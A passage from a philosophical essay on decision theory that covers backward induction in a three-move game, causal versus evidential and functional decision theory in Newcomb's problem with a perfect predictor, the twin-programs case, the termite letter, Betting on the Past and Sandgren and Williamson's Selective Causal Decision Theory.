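Stalnaker separates what a move would cause from what someone would come to believe on learning of it. A standard pair of sentences shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that goes back to Ernest Adams in 1970:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

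Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." This is an epistemic conditional, about what to believe on learning that Oswald was innocent. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a causal conditional, about how events would have gone without Oswald's act. It is false if Oswald acted alone and nobody else was ready to kill Kennedy.

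Two similar conditionals apply to Ann:

- Causal: if Ann continued at the start, she would still stop at her last move.
- Epistemic: if Bob learned that Ann had continued, he would conclude that she was likely to continue again.

Ann's first move doesn't change her preference for 4 over 3, so she would still stop at the end. But Bob can't observe her preferences or how carefully she thinks, so he has to infer them from what she does. Even if he accepts before the game the causal conditional that Ann would still stop at the end if she continued at her first move, seeing her continue might make him give it up. An argument for stopping therefore can't infer that Bob would expect Ann to be rational at her last move just from the fact that she would be.

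The same confusion can arise when players choose independently. In a note to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker considers games with at least three players in which nobody's choice influences anyone else's. A third player may still reasonably treat one player's choice as evidence about another's. Stalnaker connects this distinction between influence and evidence with the one behind CDT.

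In the three-move game, Ann's decision involves both evidence and causation. Bob would treat her move as evidence about what she will do next, but he would have that evidence only because she moved. From Ann's point of view, his new belief would be an effect of her move, even if the belief was false.

### Common knowledge of rationality

Game theorists have long argued over whether Ann must stop if she and Bob have common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both are rational, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that this assumption leads to the backward induction outcome. Others disagreed. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists Ken Binmore, Dov Samet and Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models were incomplete, and Kaushik Basu, Cristina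 Bicchieri and Giacomo Bonanno among those who found common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent in such games.

Common knowledge of rationality is supposed to guarantee that Ann stops. The usual objection is that the argument for stopping relies on what Bob would do if she continued, but in that case the assumption would be false and he might no longer have any reason to trust her. *Grappling With the Centipede* argues that players would have to stay confident of rational play even at points that only irrational play could reach.

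Aumann's theorem assumes what he calls substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose rationally at every one of their moves, including moves they know they will never make. This assumption relies on counterfactuals, but Aumann says in his 1995 paper that nobody can discuss decision making without them, because "Making a decision means choosing among alternatives" (quoted in Bonanno, *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

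Aumann and Stalnaker stated apparently contradictory theorems. Aumann's theorem is that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker's is that it does not. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* shows that both are correct, because they interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows in the actual situation, where Ann stops. Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe in the nearest situation where Ann continues, and Bob's beliefs there may be different. Halpern recovers Aumann's theorem by adding the assumption, roughly, that reaching a point in the game would not lead a player to consider possible any later play by the others that the player had previously ruled out.

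With different payoffs, Stalnaker's interpretation can give a different result from backward induction. Suppose the three moves are the same, but both players get 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her last move and 3 if neither ever stops. Backward induction has both players continue at every move. But suppose Bob would take Ann's continuing as a sign that she chooses badly, and would think it more than two-thirds likely that she would stop at her last move. He would then stop, so Ann, who knows this, stops at once. Her choice is rational, and so is Bob's plan, given what he would believe. They both know all this, yet each gets 2 instead of the 3 that backward induction would give them.

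Aumann's 1998 paper shows that a weaker assumption is enough for the original game. He assumes common knowledge, at the start, only that the players choose rationally at the moves they actually get to make. Suppose play could reach Ann's last move under that assumption. She would stop there, and Bob would know this at his own move, so continuing would have been irrational for him. Play therefore can't get past Bob. Ann knows this too, so she stops at once, because she would get 2 by stopping and only 1 by continuing. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone would think after an irrational move.

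"Rationally" here has to mean rationally given what the player knows when they move. Aumann shows why with an example in which Ann plans to continue and then stop, but Bob doesn't know this at the start. For all he knows, she plans to stop at once but would continue at her last move if she got there. If she had that plan and Bob's turn came, continuing would pay him 6 instead of 4, so before play begins he can't be sure that a plan to continue is a mistake. But once he sees Ann continue, he can tell that she has the other plan and will stop at the end. A test based only on what he knew at the start still counts him as rational to continue.

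Knowledge in Aumann's models is also never mistaken. If Bob knows that Ann will stop, he can't be surprised by her continuing. Stalnaker objects that applying the same rule to belief leaves players nothing to revise and makes them "Cartesian skeptics", certain only of necessary truths and their own states of mind. If players merely believe in each other's rationality, Ann can have a good reason to continue. Suppose Bob thinks Ann expects him to stop, so he is sure she will stop at once. But Ann has correctly worked out that if she continues, he will take it as a sign of carelessness and continue too. She continues, he continues, and she stops with 4. Bob was right that Ann was rational, but he was mistaken about what she expected him to do. Binmore later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably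 reinterpreted.

Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that, within Aumann's framework, backward induction requires each player to know that the players will be rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob therefore has to trust Ann to be rational at her last move, whatever he thinks of her first. That seems reasonable if he thinks she continued by accident, but much less so if he thinks she continued out of poor judgement. Rationality alone doesn't seem to determine which explanation he should prefer, so I read Aumann's theorems as results about players who keep this trust, or never have it tested, rather than as a proof that all rational players stop.

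### Why causal decision theory counts the move

CDT doesn't need to settle that dispute to evaluate Ann's choice. It needs only her credence about how Bob would respond. Let *p* be her credence that he would continue if she did, and suppose she would stop at her last move. Her options at the start are worth:

- Stop: 2
- Continue: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 4 = 1 + 3*p*

She should continue if *p* is more than one in three. If she is certain that Bob would stop, continuing is worth 1 and she should stop. The 1 still belongs in the comparison even if she is also certain that she will stop, and so that Bob will never move. Only her own choice keeps Bob from moving, whereas an unreachable outcome is ruled out by a fact she can't influence.

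Under causal decision theory, Ann also holds Bob's policy for interpreting surprises fixed when she compares her options, because it was in place before she moved. She lets his belief about her last move vary, because it depends on what he sees her do. She doesn't need to backtrack by supposing that she would have been a different sort of person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a deliberating agent should not imagine gratuitous changes in their own basic desires. If Ann continued, Bob might conclude that she would rather have 3 than 4. Ann should allow for this belief without supposing that it would be true. If she did suppose it were true, she would expect to end up with 3 when Bob continued, and would wrongly refuse to continue unless *p* was above one half.

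If Bob had to choose without seeing Ann's move, she could not influence his choice. Bonanno states a condition that many theorists impose on such games: a player who supposes acting differently should keep the same beliefs about what the other player is choosing. Causal theorists apply this condition to the two like-minded people in separate rooms. In the three-move game, Ann can hold fixed only what Bob would do if he got a turn, because her own move determines whether he gets one.

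In CDT, possibilities like Bob's turn matter in individual decisions as well as in games. A cook who is certain not to touch a hot stove still has a reason not to touch it, because touching it would cause a burn. The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole wrote that events with zero probability are irrelevant in individual decisions, whereas in games it is important what would happen if a player played differently. Stalnaker replies that this contrast is an accident of how theorists formulated decision theory and game theory, and CDT supports his view.

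## A predictor who is never wrong

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that the predictor has not made a mistake. The prizes are the same as before, but two cells of the table now have probability zero.

| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 (will not happen) |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 (will not happen) | $1,000 |

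CDT still favours two boxes by $1,000. That advantage comes from comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 in the left column and $1,000 with $0 in the right. Each comparison needs an excluded cell, because nobody will ever get the $1,001,000 or the $0. Without those cells, the only outcomes left are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

*Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem*, an online post, marks both of those cells "not possible" and calls considering them an epistemic failure. On this view, the agent is choosing between a million dollars and a thousand.

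### Leaving out impossible outcomes

Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, begins with the complaint that decision theorists fiercely debate even the seemingly obvious basics, and asks how they could ever settle the matter. The principle in the title, that impossible outcomes are irrelevant to a decision, gives an argument against CDT that doesn't start from anyone's intuitions about boxes:

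1. An outcome that cannot happen should make no difference to which option is best.
2. So changing the prize for such an outcome, and nothing else, should not change which option is best.
3. If the predictor cannot err, two-boxing with a full box cannot happen.
4. Changing the prize for two-boxing with a full box can change what CDT recommends.
5. So CDT gives weight to something irrelevant.

Step 4 is easy to check. Take an agent who thinks it 20% likely that the box is full, and add a rule that anyone who takes both boxes when the opaque one is full must hand everything back. The prize in that cell falls from $1,001,000 to nothing, and the causal expected utilities become:

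- One box: 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200,000
- Two boxes: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 800

CDT now recommends one box, because of a penalty that the agent is certain nobody will ever pay.

A causal theorist will probably reject step 1. Penalties often matter even when nobody incurs them, as the risk of a burn matters to the cook beside the hot stove. A comment on *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem* makes the same point with an example adapted from Gary Drescher, in which someone wrongly reasons that a rational person never walks into traffic, so traffic cannot hit them, so they may as well cross.

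The principle can survive this if it applies only to outcomes that remain impossible when we suppose that the agent does the act. If the pedestrian did cross, a collision would be likely, so the collision counts. But if we suppose that the agent takes both boxes, a perfect predictor will still have left the opaque one empty.

"Impossible" also has to be relative to what the agent knows when choosing. The opaque box is already full or empty, so in one sense a whole column of the table is impossible, but the agent can't delete that column because it doesn't know which one it is. Knowledge also changes over time, so a prize for heads is possible before a coin toss but not once the agent has seen tails.

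Some philosophers would rather restrict CDT than abandon it. Kment judges an option by possible worlds that match the facts the decision doesn't affect. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson separate the counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that aren't.

### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related charge in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their causal decision theorist, Carl, meets a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Carl thinks he would have got nothing if he had taken only the opaque box, but that would require the perfect predictor to be wrong about this decision. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if Carl had been predictably disposed to take one box, the opaque box would have been full.

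The imagined mistake arises because the intervention sets the choice without changing the forecast. If the predictor is perfect, the intervention can combine a forecast and a choice that never occur together in the original causal graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should preserve only some correlations. They discuss a case from Skyrms in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. They agree with CDT that the agent may as well smoke, because the lesion doesn't respond to the agent's reasoning. But a predictor builds a model of that reasoning, so they want the agent to let the forecast vary with the choice while holding the lesion fixed. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), the agent does this by considering what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output.

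A causal theorist could answer that Carl only imagines the predictor erring, to isolate what his choice influences, and doesn't believe it will happen. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for a case where imagining an error leaves the agent worse off, and adapt a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death predicts people perfectly, and his appointment book already lists the city where he will look for the agent tomorrow. The agent is in Damascus and can stay or flee to Aleppo for $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000, but Death will be wherever the agent goes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should obviously stay and save the $1,000.

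Let *q* be Carl's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Holding Death's location fixed, he calculates:

- Stay: (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000
- Flee: *q* × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If Carl expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once he expects to flee, staying looks better. When *q* is 0.5005, both options are worth 499,500. Joyce has proposed that a causal theorist's deliberation should settle at this kind of balance.

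Now someone offers Carl, for $1, a random coin that even Death can't predict. If the coin picks the city, Carl has a 50% chance of living and a 50% chance of paying for the journey, which is worth 500,000 − 500 = 499,500 before the price of the coin. Carl calculates that staying or fleeing without the coin is worth just as much, so he turns it down. Yet he is certain that he will die without the coin and thinks he would have an even chance of living with it.

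This case is harder for defenders of CDT to explain away than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that one-boxers get rich because their boxes contain more money. People who buy the coin don't face a better situation, since one city is safe and the other fatal whether or not they buy it. Refusing the coin looks like a plain mistake, and Carl makes it because he values each city as if Death's location were independent of his choice.

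### Programs that cannot disagree

The same difficulty arises without a predictor. In a story by Leslie (1991), a traveller comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but feels flesh when he touches it. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the flesh belongs to his double. The traveller wonders whether he has twice the power he thought he had, since he can apparently make the double kick or wave by doing so himself.

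In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith (2021) turns this into a decision problem. Two identical, deterministic AI programs are far apart and receive the same inputs. Each cares only about its own money, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. If both send, each gets $1,000,000. If both take, each gets $1,000. If one takes while the other sends, the taker gets $1,001,000 and the sender gets nothing.

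The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, since neither program influences the other. Carlsmith finds this crazy, because the programs will do the same thing unless something malfunctions. If one writes a message on its whiteboard, the same words appear on the other's. Carlsmith concludes that an agent can in some sense control events that it doesn't cause. The usual causalist complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people has less force here, because nobody is rewarding irrationality.

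A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that "control" is a misleading word for correlation. The copying is a common cause of the two choices, and causal theorists have always accepted that effects of a common cause can be correlated without either controlling the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think the link is closer than that. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336. Neither display affects the other, but they can't differ unless one calculator has a fault. Identical programs are like the calculators because they compute the same function on the same input.

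This comparison also raises a problem for CDT's opponents. If the programs will in fact take the $1,000, then it is a mathematical fact that this code, given this input, produces "take". Asking what would happen if it produced "send" means supposing something mathematically false. A conditional whose "if" clause could not be true is called a counterpossible. Soares and Benja Fallenstein accept this consequence in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, which argues that an agent embedded in its environment needs a theory of counterpossibles. They try to build one with graphical models and then with proof search.

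So the objection that CDT imagines something impossible can't be enough, because an agent who varies both choices together in the twins' case also imagines something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that the programs' shared output is the right thing to vary, even when varying it contradicts mathematics.

### Does certainty matter?

Sobel argued that making the predictor perfect doesn't change the case for taking both boxes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, an agent who takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000 but would still have done better by taking both, because the million was already in the opaque box and the transparent one held another $1,000. A perfect predictor makes one-boxing better evidence that the opaque box is full, but one-boxing still doesn't cause the money to be there.

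Sobel's reply uses a counterfactual that holds the forecast fixed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use one that lets it change. In *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by Sobel, Fischer (2001) describes a similar disagreement between Lewis and Terence Horgan as a standoff. Neither side can refute the other by repeating its preferred counterfactual.

*Two-boxing is irrational* instead attacks the two-boxer's aim. Someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify the decision only by the aim of "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". According to the article, an aim with a "would" in it justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to an aim that the agent can state without a "would". A causal theorist could offer "getting everything that is in the two boxes", which is an intelligible aim. But if asked why that matters more than being a millionaire, the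 theorist will probably mention what one-boxing would have left behind, which brings back the "would".

The step from near-perfect to perfect accuracy is a problem for anyone who two-boxes against a fallible predictor but one-boxes against a perfect one. Here are the expected values at three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | One box (EDT) | Two boxes (EDT) | Advantage of two boxes (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
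| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Standard causal decision theory and evidential decision theory each give the same recommendation whether the predictor errs once in a million cases or never. A causal theorist who deletes outcomes only when their probability is exactly zero gives up two-boxing when the error rate falls from one in a million to zero. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Arif Ahmed calls a predictor infallible if it is "certainly actually correct". He argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and that people think so because of a well-documented cognitive illusion.

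This argument counts against switching answers when the predictor's accuracy reaches 100%, but it doesn't favour CDT over EDT. A causal theorist can argue that since taking both boxes is right at 99%, it is right at 100%. An evidential theorist can start with the perfect predictor, where one-boxing seems obvious to many people, and argue that it is also right at 99%.

Fischer defends a switch, though not at the point where the agent becomes certain. He distinguishes a predictor who never errs from one who *could not* err, and he assumes that an agent can do only what is compatible with the actual past. If the predictor merely never errs, the agent could take one box or both after either forecast. Taking both pays $1,000 more in either case, so Fischer recommends it.

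If the predictor cannot be wrong, the agent can only do what was predicted, whether that is taking one box or both. The dominance argument then fails, because it requires both acts to be available in the same state. Since the agent doesn't know which act is available, Fischer compares the world where the agent takes one box with the world where the agent takes both, and recommends taking one.

Fischer has a point about dominance, but the last step is weaker. Causal theorists don't dispute that the one-boxing world is the better one to be in, but they deny that this gives the agent a reason to take one box when the choice doesn't influence the contents.

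### If only one act is possible

Sobel called Fischer's conclusion "doubly strange". If only one act is possible, there is no choice to be rational about. Someone who is sure that one of two doors is sealed, without knowing which, can wonder which door they will leave by, but according to Sobel they can't deliberate about it. Sobel added that, on Fischer's own assumptions, whatever the agent does should be rational by default, because nothing else was possible.

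A comment on Carlsmith's essay raises the same problem for the twins. Carlsmith excludes the outcomes where they choose differently and compares the two where they choose the same. But the code and the inputs already exist and allow only one output. If both programs will take the $1,000, it is also impossible for both to send $1,000,000. Excluding every impossible outcome therefore leaves only one, so there is nothing to compare.

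This would be a decisive objection if "impossible" meant "incompatible with the facts", because no deterministic agent could then compare options. But the principle doesn't have this consequence if it excludes only what the agent knows to be impossible. Before deciding, each program knows that its twin will match it but doesn't know what they will both do, so two outcomes remain. Fischer answers Sobel in much the same way. An agent who doesn't know which door is sealed can still ask which one they have better reason to choose.

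Another commenter compares the twins to a chess program. The program's code and the position on the board may determine its next move, but it still has to compare moves to find that one. The search is therefore not pointless, even if its result is predetermined.

The reply works less well for agents who can predict themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares note that standard EDT doesn't prescribe one-boxing to an agent who is already certain of taking both boxes. An agent who ruled out options because it predicted it wouldn't take them could miss out on a million dollars by becoming certain too early that it would take both boxes. It has to suppose each act in turn, including any it is certain not to do, and only then exclude the states that don't fit that act. This requires a rule for supposing something with zero credence, which Bob also needed in the three-move game.

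### The termite letter

Even with that repair, deleting impossible outcomes can lead to bad decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the rumour is false and the homeowner would pay, or the rumour is true and the homeowner would refuse. The homeowner has just received the letter, which explains all this.

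| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,001,000 (will not happen) |
| Refuse | $0 (will not happen) | −$1,000,000 |

Paying does nothing about termites, but deleting the impossible cells makes it seem the better choice, because the remaining losses are $1,000 for paying and $1,000,000 for refusing. EDT also recommends paying. Suppose such rumours are true one time in ten. Homeowners who would pay lose an average of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900, because they get the letter and pay whenever the rumour is false. Homeowners who would refuse have termites just as often and lose an average of $100,000.

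Adding $1,001,000 to every cell turns this table into Newcomb's, where paying corresponds to one-boxing and the same two cells are excluded. A rule based only on the payoffs and on which cells are impossible must therefore treat the two problems alike. Anyone who wants to take one box but refuse to pay, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, needs a further reason to treat the forecast as varying with the choice and the termites as fixed.

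Carl also refuses to pay, because he holds the termites fixed. But he thinks that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and still have had termites, so the predictor would have been wrong. An agent who follows FDT thinks that if they were disposed to pay and their house had termites, they would not have received the letter. This avoids supposing that the predictor made a mistake, but it means the agent gives weight to a situation without a letter when they already have the letter.

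## Betting on the past when laws are deterministic

An agent's decision table can have two impossible cells even if nobody has made a forecast. When the laws are deterministic, yesterday's state of the world determines what the agent will do today, so a bet about yesterday can have the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Arif Ahmed describes such a bet, which philosophers call Betting on the Past, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy has a proposition, P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket, and Suzie must choose between two bets on P. Before she chooses, Billy tells her that P is the proposition that the past was such as to make her take the second bet.

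In Kment's version, the agent bets by raising an arm or keeping it down. P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of the actual world, makes it necessary that the agent does not raise the arm. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the agent has no influence on them or on what happened yesterday.

| | P is true | P is false |
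|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 (will not happen) | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 (will not happen) |

If the agent raises the arm, P was false and the agent loses $1. If the agent keeps it down, P was true and the agent wins $1. Ahmed and Kment think keeping the arm down is the only rational choice. Kment compares raising it to betting that you are not taking that very bet. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could make any amount of money by repeatedly offering the bet to someone who always raised the arm.

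### Why causal decision theory recommends the losing bet

Let *p* be the agent's credence in P. Since the agent has no influence on P, CDT uses *p* in both rows:

- Raise the arm: *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 11*p* − 1
- Keep it down: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = 11*p* − 10

CDT values raising the arm at $9 more than keeping it down, whatever *p* is. If *p* is one half, raising it has a value of 4.50 and keeping it down has a value of −4.50. As the agent becomes sure of raising the arm, *p* falls towards zero and these values approach −1 and −10, so further thought doesn't change the recommendation. Carl kept changing his mind about where to go to avoid Death, but here he would raise his arm knowing that he would lose $1. EDT recommends keeping the arm down, because it gives that a value of 1 and raising the arm a value of −1.

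CDT gives weight to winning $10, which the agent is certain will not happen, because of its usual interpretation of "if the agent raised the arm". Under deterministic laws, no world with a different act can both match our entire past and obey all our laws. Lewis's compromise is a world that matches ours until shortly before the act, departs from it through a small miracle (a slight breach of our laws), and obeys those laws from then on. In Ahmed's illustration, Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine. In the nearest world where he does, a neuron fires that did not fire in ours, he presses the button, and the machine washes his clothes as usual.

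Suppose P is true, so the agent keeps the arm down. In the nearest world where the agent raises it, everything was the same at noon yesterday, but a neuron fires in violation of our laws just before the decision. P is still true in that world, because it concerns yesterday's state and the laws of *our* world, so the agent wins $10. CDT gives this outcome a weight of *p*. If P is false, the agent raises the arm. In the nearest world where it stays down, P is still false and the agent loses $10. CDT gives that loss a weight of 1 − *p*.

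Without the phrase "of the actual world", P would be about the laws of whichever world is being considered. In the world with the miracle, the arm goes up, so that world's past and laws can't have determined that it would stay down. P would then be false there, and the agent would have some influence over whether P is true.

A causal theorist might instead claim that the agent influences P even with the phrase included. Some theories hold that causes are essentially things agents can use to control other things, and the correlation between the arm and yesterday's state might count as control. Ahmed replies that if determinism is true, this would mean that all our actions affect the distant events that caused them, which he thinks a theory of causation should not imply.

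### The same bet with different columns

Ahmed also redraws the table. The new columns show whether the actual laws of nature hold up to five minutes after the choice.

| | The laws hold | Something breaks the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | −$1 | $10 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The payoffs match the original table in every world that is relevant under CDT, since Suzie could raise her arm when P is true, or lower it when P is false, only by a miracle. But neither act is now better in both columns. Raising her arm is a bet, at ten to one, on a violation of the laws of nature, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

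A causal theorist could object to these columns, just as they could object to the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong" in Newcomb's problem. On Lewis's account, whether the laws hold depends counterfactually on the act, because acting differently would require a miracle. But causal theorists don't usually want to claim that people influence the laws of nature by raising their arms. If nobody influences the laws, the new columns seem as legitimate as the old ones.

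McNamara accepts both tables as good representations of the problem and attributes their conflict to counterfactuals that depend on context. For example, it can be right to say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or Caesar's own. McNamara suggests that a decision problem also makes certain questions salient, and that an agent should hold the answers to them fixed. In the bet, the agent can't hold fixed both the truth about P and the truth about the laws while varying the act. McNamara's version of CDT for such conflicts recommends keeping the arm down.

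### Causal theorists who accept the bet

Other causal theorists would raise the arm. Weirich (2015) explains their reasoning in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Raising the arm is evidence that P is false and that the agent will lose $1. But if P is false, keeping the arm down would have lost $10. Similarly, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 reasons that taking one box would have brought nothing.

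Elga points out that the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem applies just as well to the bet, and concludes that people who sympathise with CDT are under some pressure to raise the arm.

Ahmed accepts the structural similarity but thinks the bet is a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem. Many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor never errs, but everyone Ahmed tried the bet on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred the winning option. A causal theorist can also dismiss a perfect predictor as science fiction. Determinism is harder to dismiss because plenty of sensible people believe both that they choose freely and that the past determines their choices.

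The wording of the bet may explain some of this agreement. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* suggests that people hear P as the claim that the past will cause the arm to stay down. An agent can make that claim false by raising the arm, so CDT would also recommend keeping it down. People may also imagine Billy settling the bet by watching Suzie's arm. Her winnings would then depend on her arm and not on the past, and CDT would again recommend the winning option.

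The essay therefore replaces the bet with a pair of desires. You strongly want the world 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that leads by law to your lowering your hand now. You also enjoy raising your hand, which you can do, whereas you can do nothing about the distant past. The essay compares the past state to a prediction and leans towards raising the hand, though without a strong intuition. This seems a fair challenge to Ahmed's survey of people in seminars and pubs, because the payoffs have the same structure but the case for lowering the hand no longer seems obvious.

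Sandgren and Williamson call causal theorists who accept such bets "die-hard" causalists, and ask why accepting them isn't wishful thinking. Raising the arm can win money only if something breaks the laws. Weirich explains the choice as limiting a loss, which sounds less like wishful thinking. But keeping the arm down when P is false would also break the laws, so the $10 loss the agent avoids is as impossible as the $10 win.

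### Whether the agent has a decision to make

James Joyce defends CDT by denying that the bet is a genuine decision. In Newcomb's problem, both options are open whether the box is full or empty, but in the bet, P and its negation each leave only one act open. Joyce argues that whatever the agent does, they "could not have done otherwise, and perforce, could not have done better". If that is right, the bet is not a genuine Newcomb problem, and it can't show that CDT gives bad advice.

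This differs slightly from Sobel's objection to predetermined choices. As Sandgren and Williamson explain it, Joyce thinks that whether an agent faces a decision depends on how the agent describes the states. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both options open even if the laws have already settled the matter. An agent who uses states that each entail a particular act is only trying to find out what they will do, which Joyce calls "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". The agent with the bet has to use such states because the payoffs depend on them.

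Sandgren and Williamson doubt that caring about a fact could take away someone's decision. They also think that agents in such cases can need advice. Suppose there are three possible pasts, and the agent can take one of two bets.

| | Past 1 (makes the agent take bet B) | Past 2 (makes the agent take bet A) | Past 3 (makes the agent take bet A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Bet B | $100 | $0 | $0 |

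Barbara is almost sure of past 2, and Ian is almost sure of past 3. Given the laws, bet A can only result in a $100 loss or a $200 win, and bet B can only result in a $100 win. It seems clear that Barbara should take B and Ian should take A, but Joyce's view does not imply which bet either of them should take.

Joyce does give advice when the agent is confident, but not certain, that the laws are deterministic. According to Kment, Joyce would have the agent consider only the possibility that the laws are not deterministic, since only then would the agent have a real choice. Joyce therefore recommends raising the arm in a version of the arm bet where both acts are open if the laws are chancy.

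Kment tests this reasoning with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. The agent is very confident that determinism is true. If only the chancy possibility counts, the agent should bet on indeterminism, because $1 is better than nothing. That seems plainly wrong, because an agent can doubt that a choice would be free under determinism and still care about losing $1,000,000 if determinism is true.

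### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson think the agent has a decision to make, but should leave some outcomes out of it. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Identify the combinations of act and state that are not worth taking seriously. If the agent is certain that doing A in state K would violate the actual laws, the agent leaves out that combination.
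2. For each act, set aside the states left out for that act, and scale up the credences in the remaining states until they add up to 1.
3. Calculate each act's causal expected utility with the new credences. An act is permissible if it has at least one state left and no other act does better.

The formula is:

EUˢ(A) = Σ Cr(K | not Dᴬ) × u(A & K)

Cr is the agent's credence, and each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Dᴬ is the claim that one of the states left out for A is true, so Cr(K | not Dᴬ) is the agent's credence in K given that none of those states is true.

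Sandgren and Williamson's main example is Simone, who is convinced that the laws are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past. Her credence in H is 0.99. If she accepts and H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000. If she accepts and H is false, she loses $10. Refusing costs nothing. But Simone has worked out that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

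| | CDT | Selective CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90 | 1 × (−10) = −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Simone can correctly think "if I bet, I would very probably win a car". Sandgren and Williamson don't deny this, and they allow that she may even be able to bet. But they argue that the counterfactual is irrelevant to what she should do, because any world where she wins the car has different laws from ours. On their view, accepting the bet would be a wishful attempt to get something she knows the laws exclude.

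CDT's recommendation to Simone is also unstable. If she became sure that she would accept, she would have to conclude that H was false, and accepting would then look worse than refusing. The two options have equal value when her credence in H is 1 in 1,001. Joyce's account of deliberation would leave her indifferent at that point. Sandgren and Williamson argue that even indifference is a mistake, because accepting can only lose her $10.

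In the arm bet, the agent leaves out P when evaluating raising the arm, and leaves out its negation when evaluating keeping it down:

- Raise the arm: Cr(not P | not P) × (−1) = −1
- Keep it down: Cr(P | P) × 1 = 1

Standard CDT can exclude a cell only by assigning zero credence to its whole column. Selective CDT excludes individual cells, so the two rows can use different weights.

These are the values that EDT gives, and Ahmed argues that no theory that ignores the impossible cells deserves to be called causal, because a causal theorist has to consider worlds that are certainly not actual in order to compare acts. Sandgren and Williamson reply that causal theorists can decide which outcomes to take seriously before they compare acts. Selective CDT leaves out an outcome because it would break the laws, not because the act is evidence against the state. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, taking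 both boxes is strong evidence against a full box, but the agent doesn't know of any law that excludes the combination, so Selective CDT keeps it and recommends two boxes. An agent who believes in determinism knows that the laws exclude *some* of the outcomes, but should keep them all if she doesn't know which ones.

Selective CDT can also give advice when each state rules out only one act. Sandgren and Williamson's example has three acts and three states.

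| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | $100 (excluded) | $0 | $0 |
| Act 2 | $10 | $0 (excluded) | $10 |
| Act 3 | $10 | $10 | $0 (excluded) |

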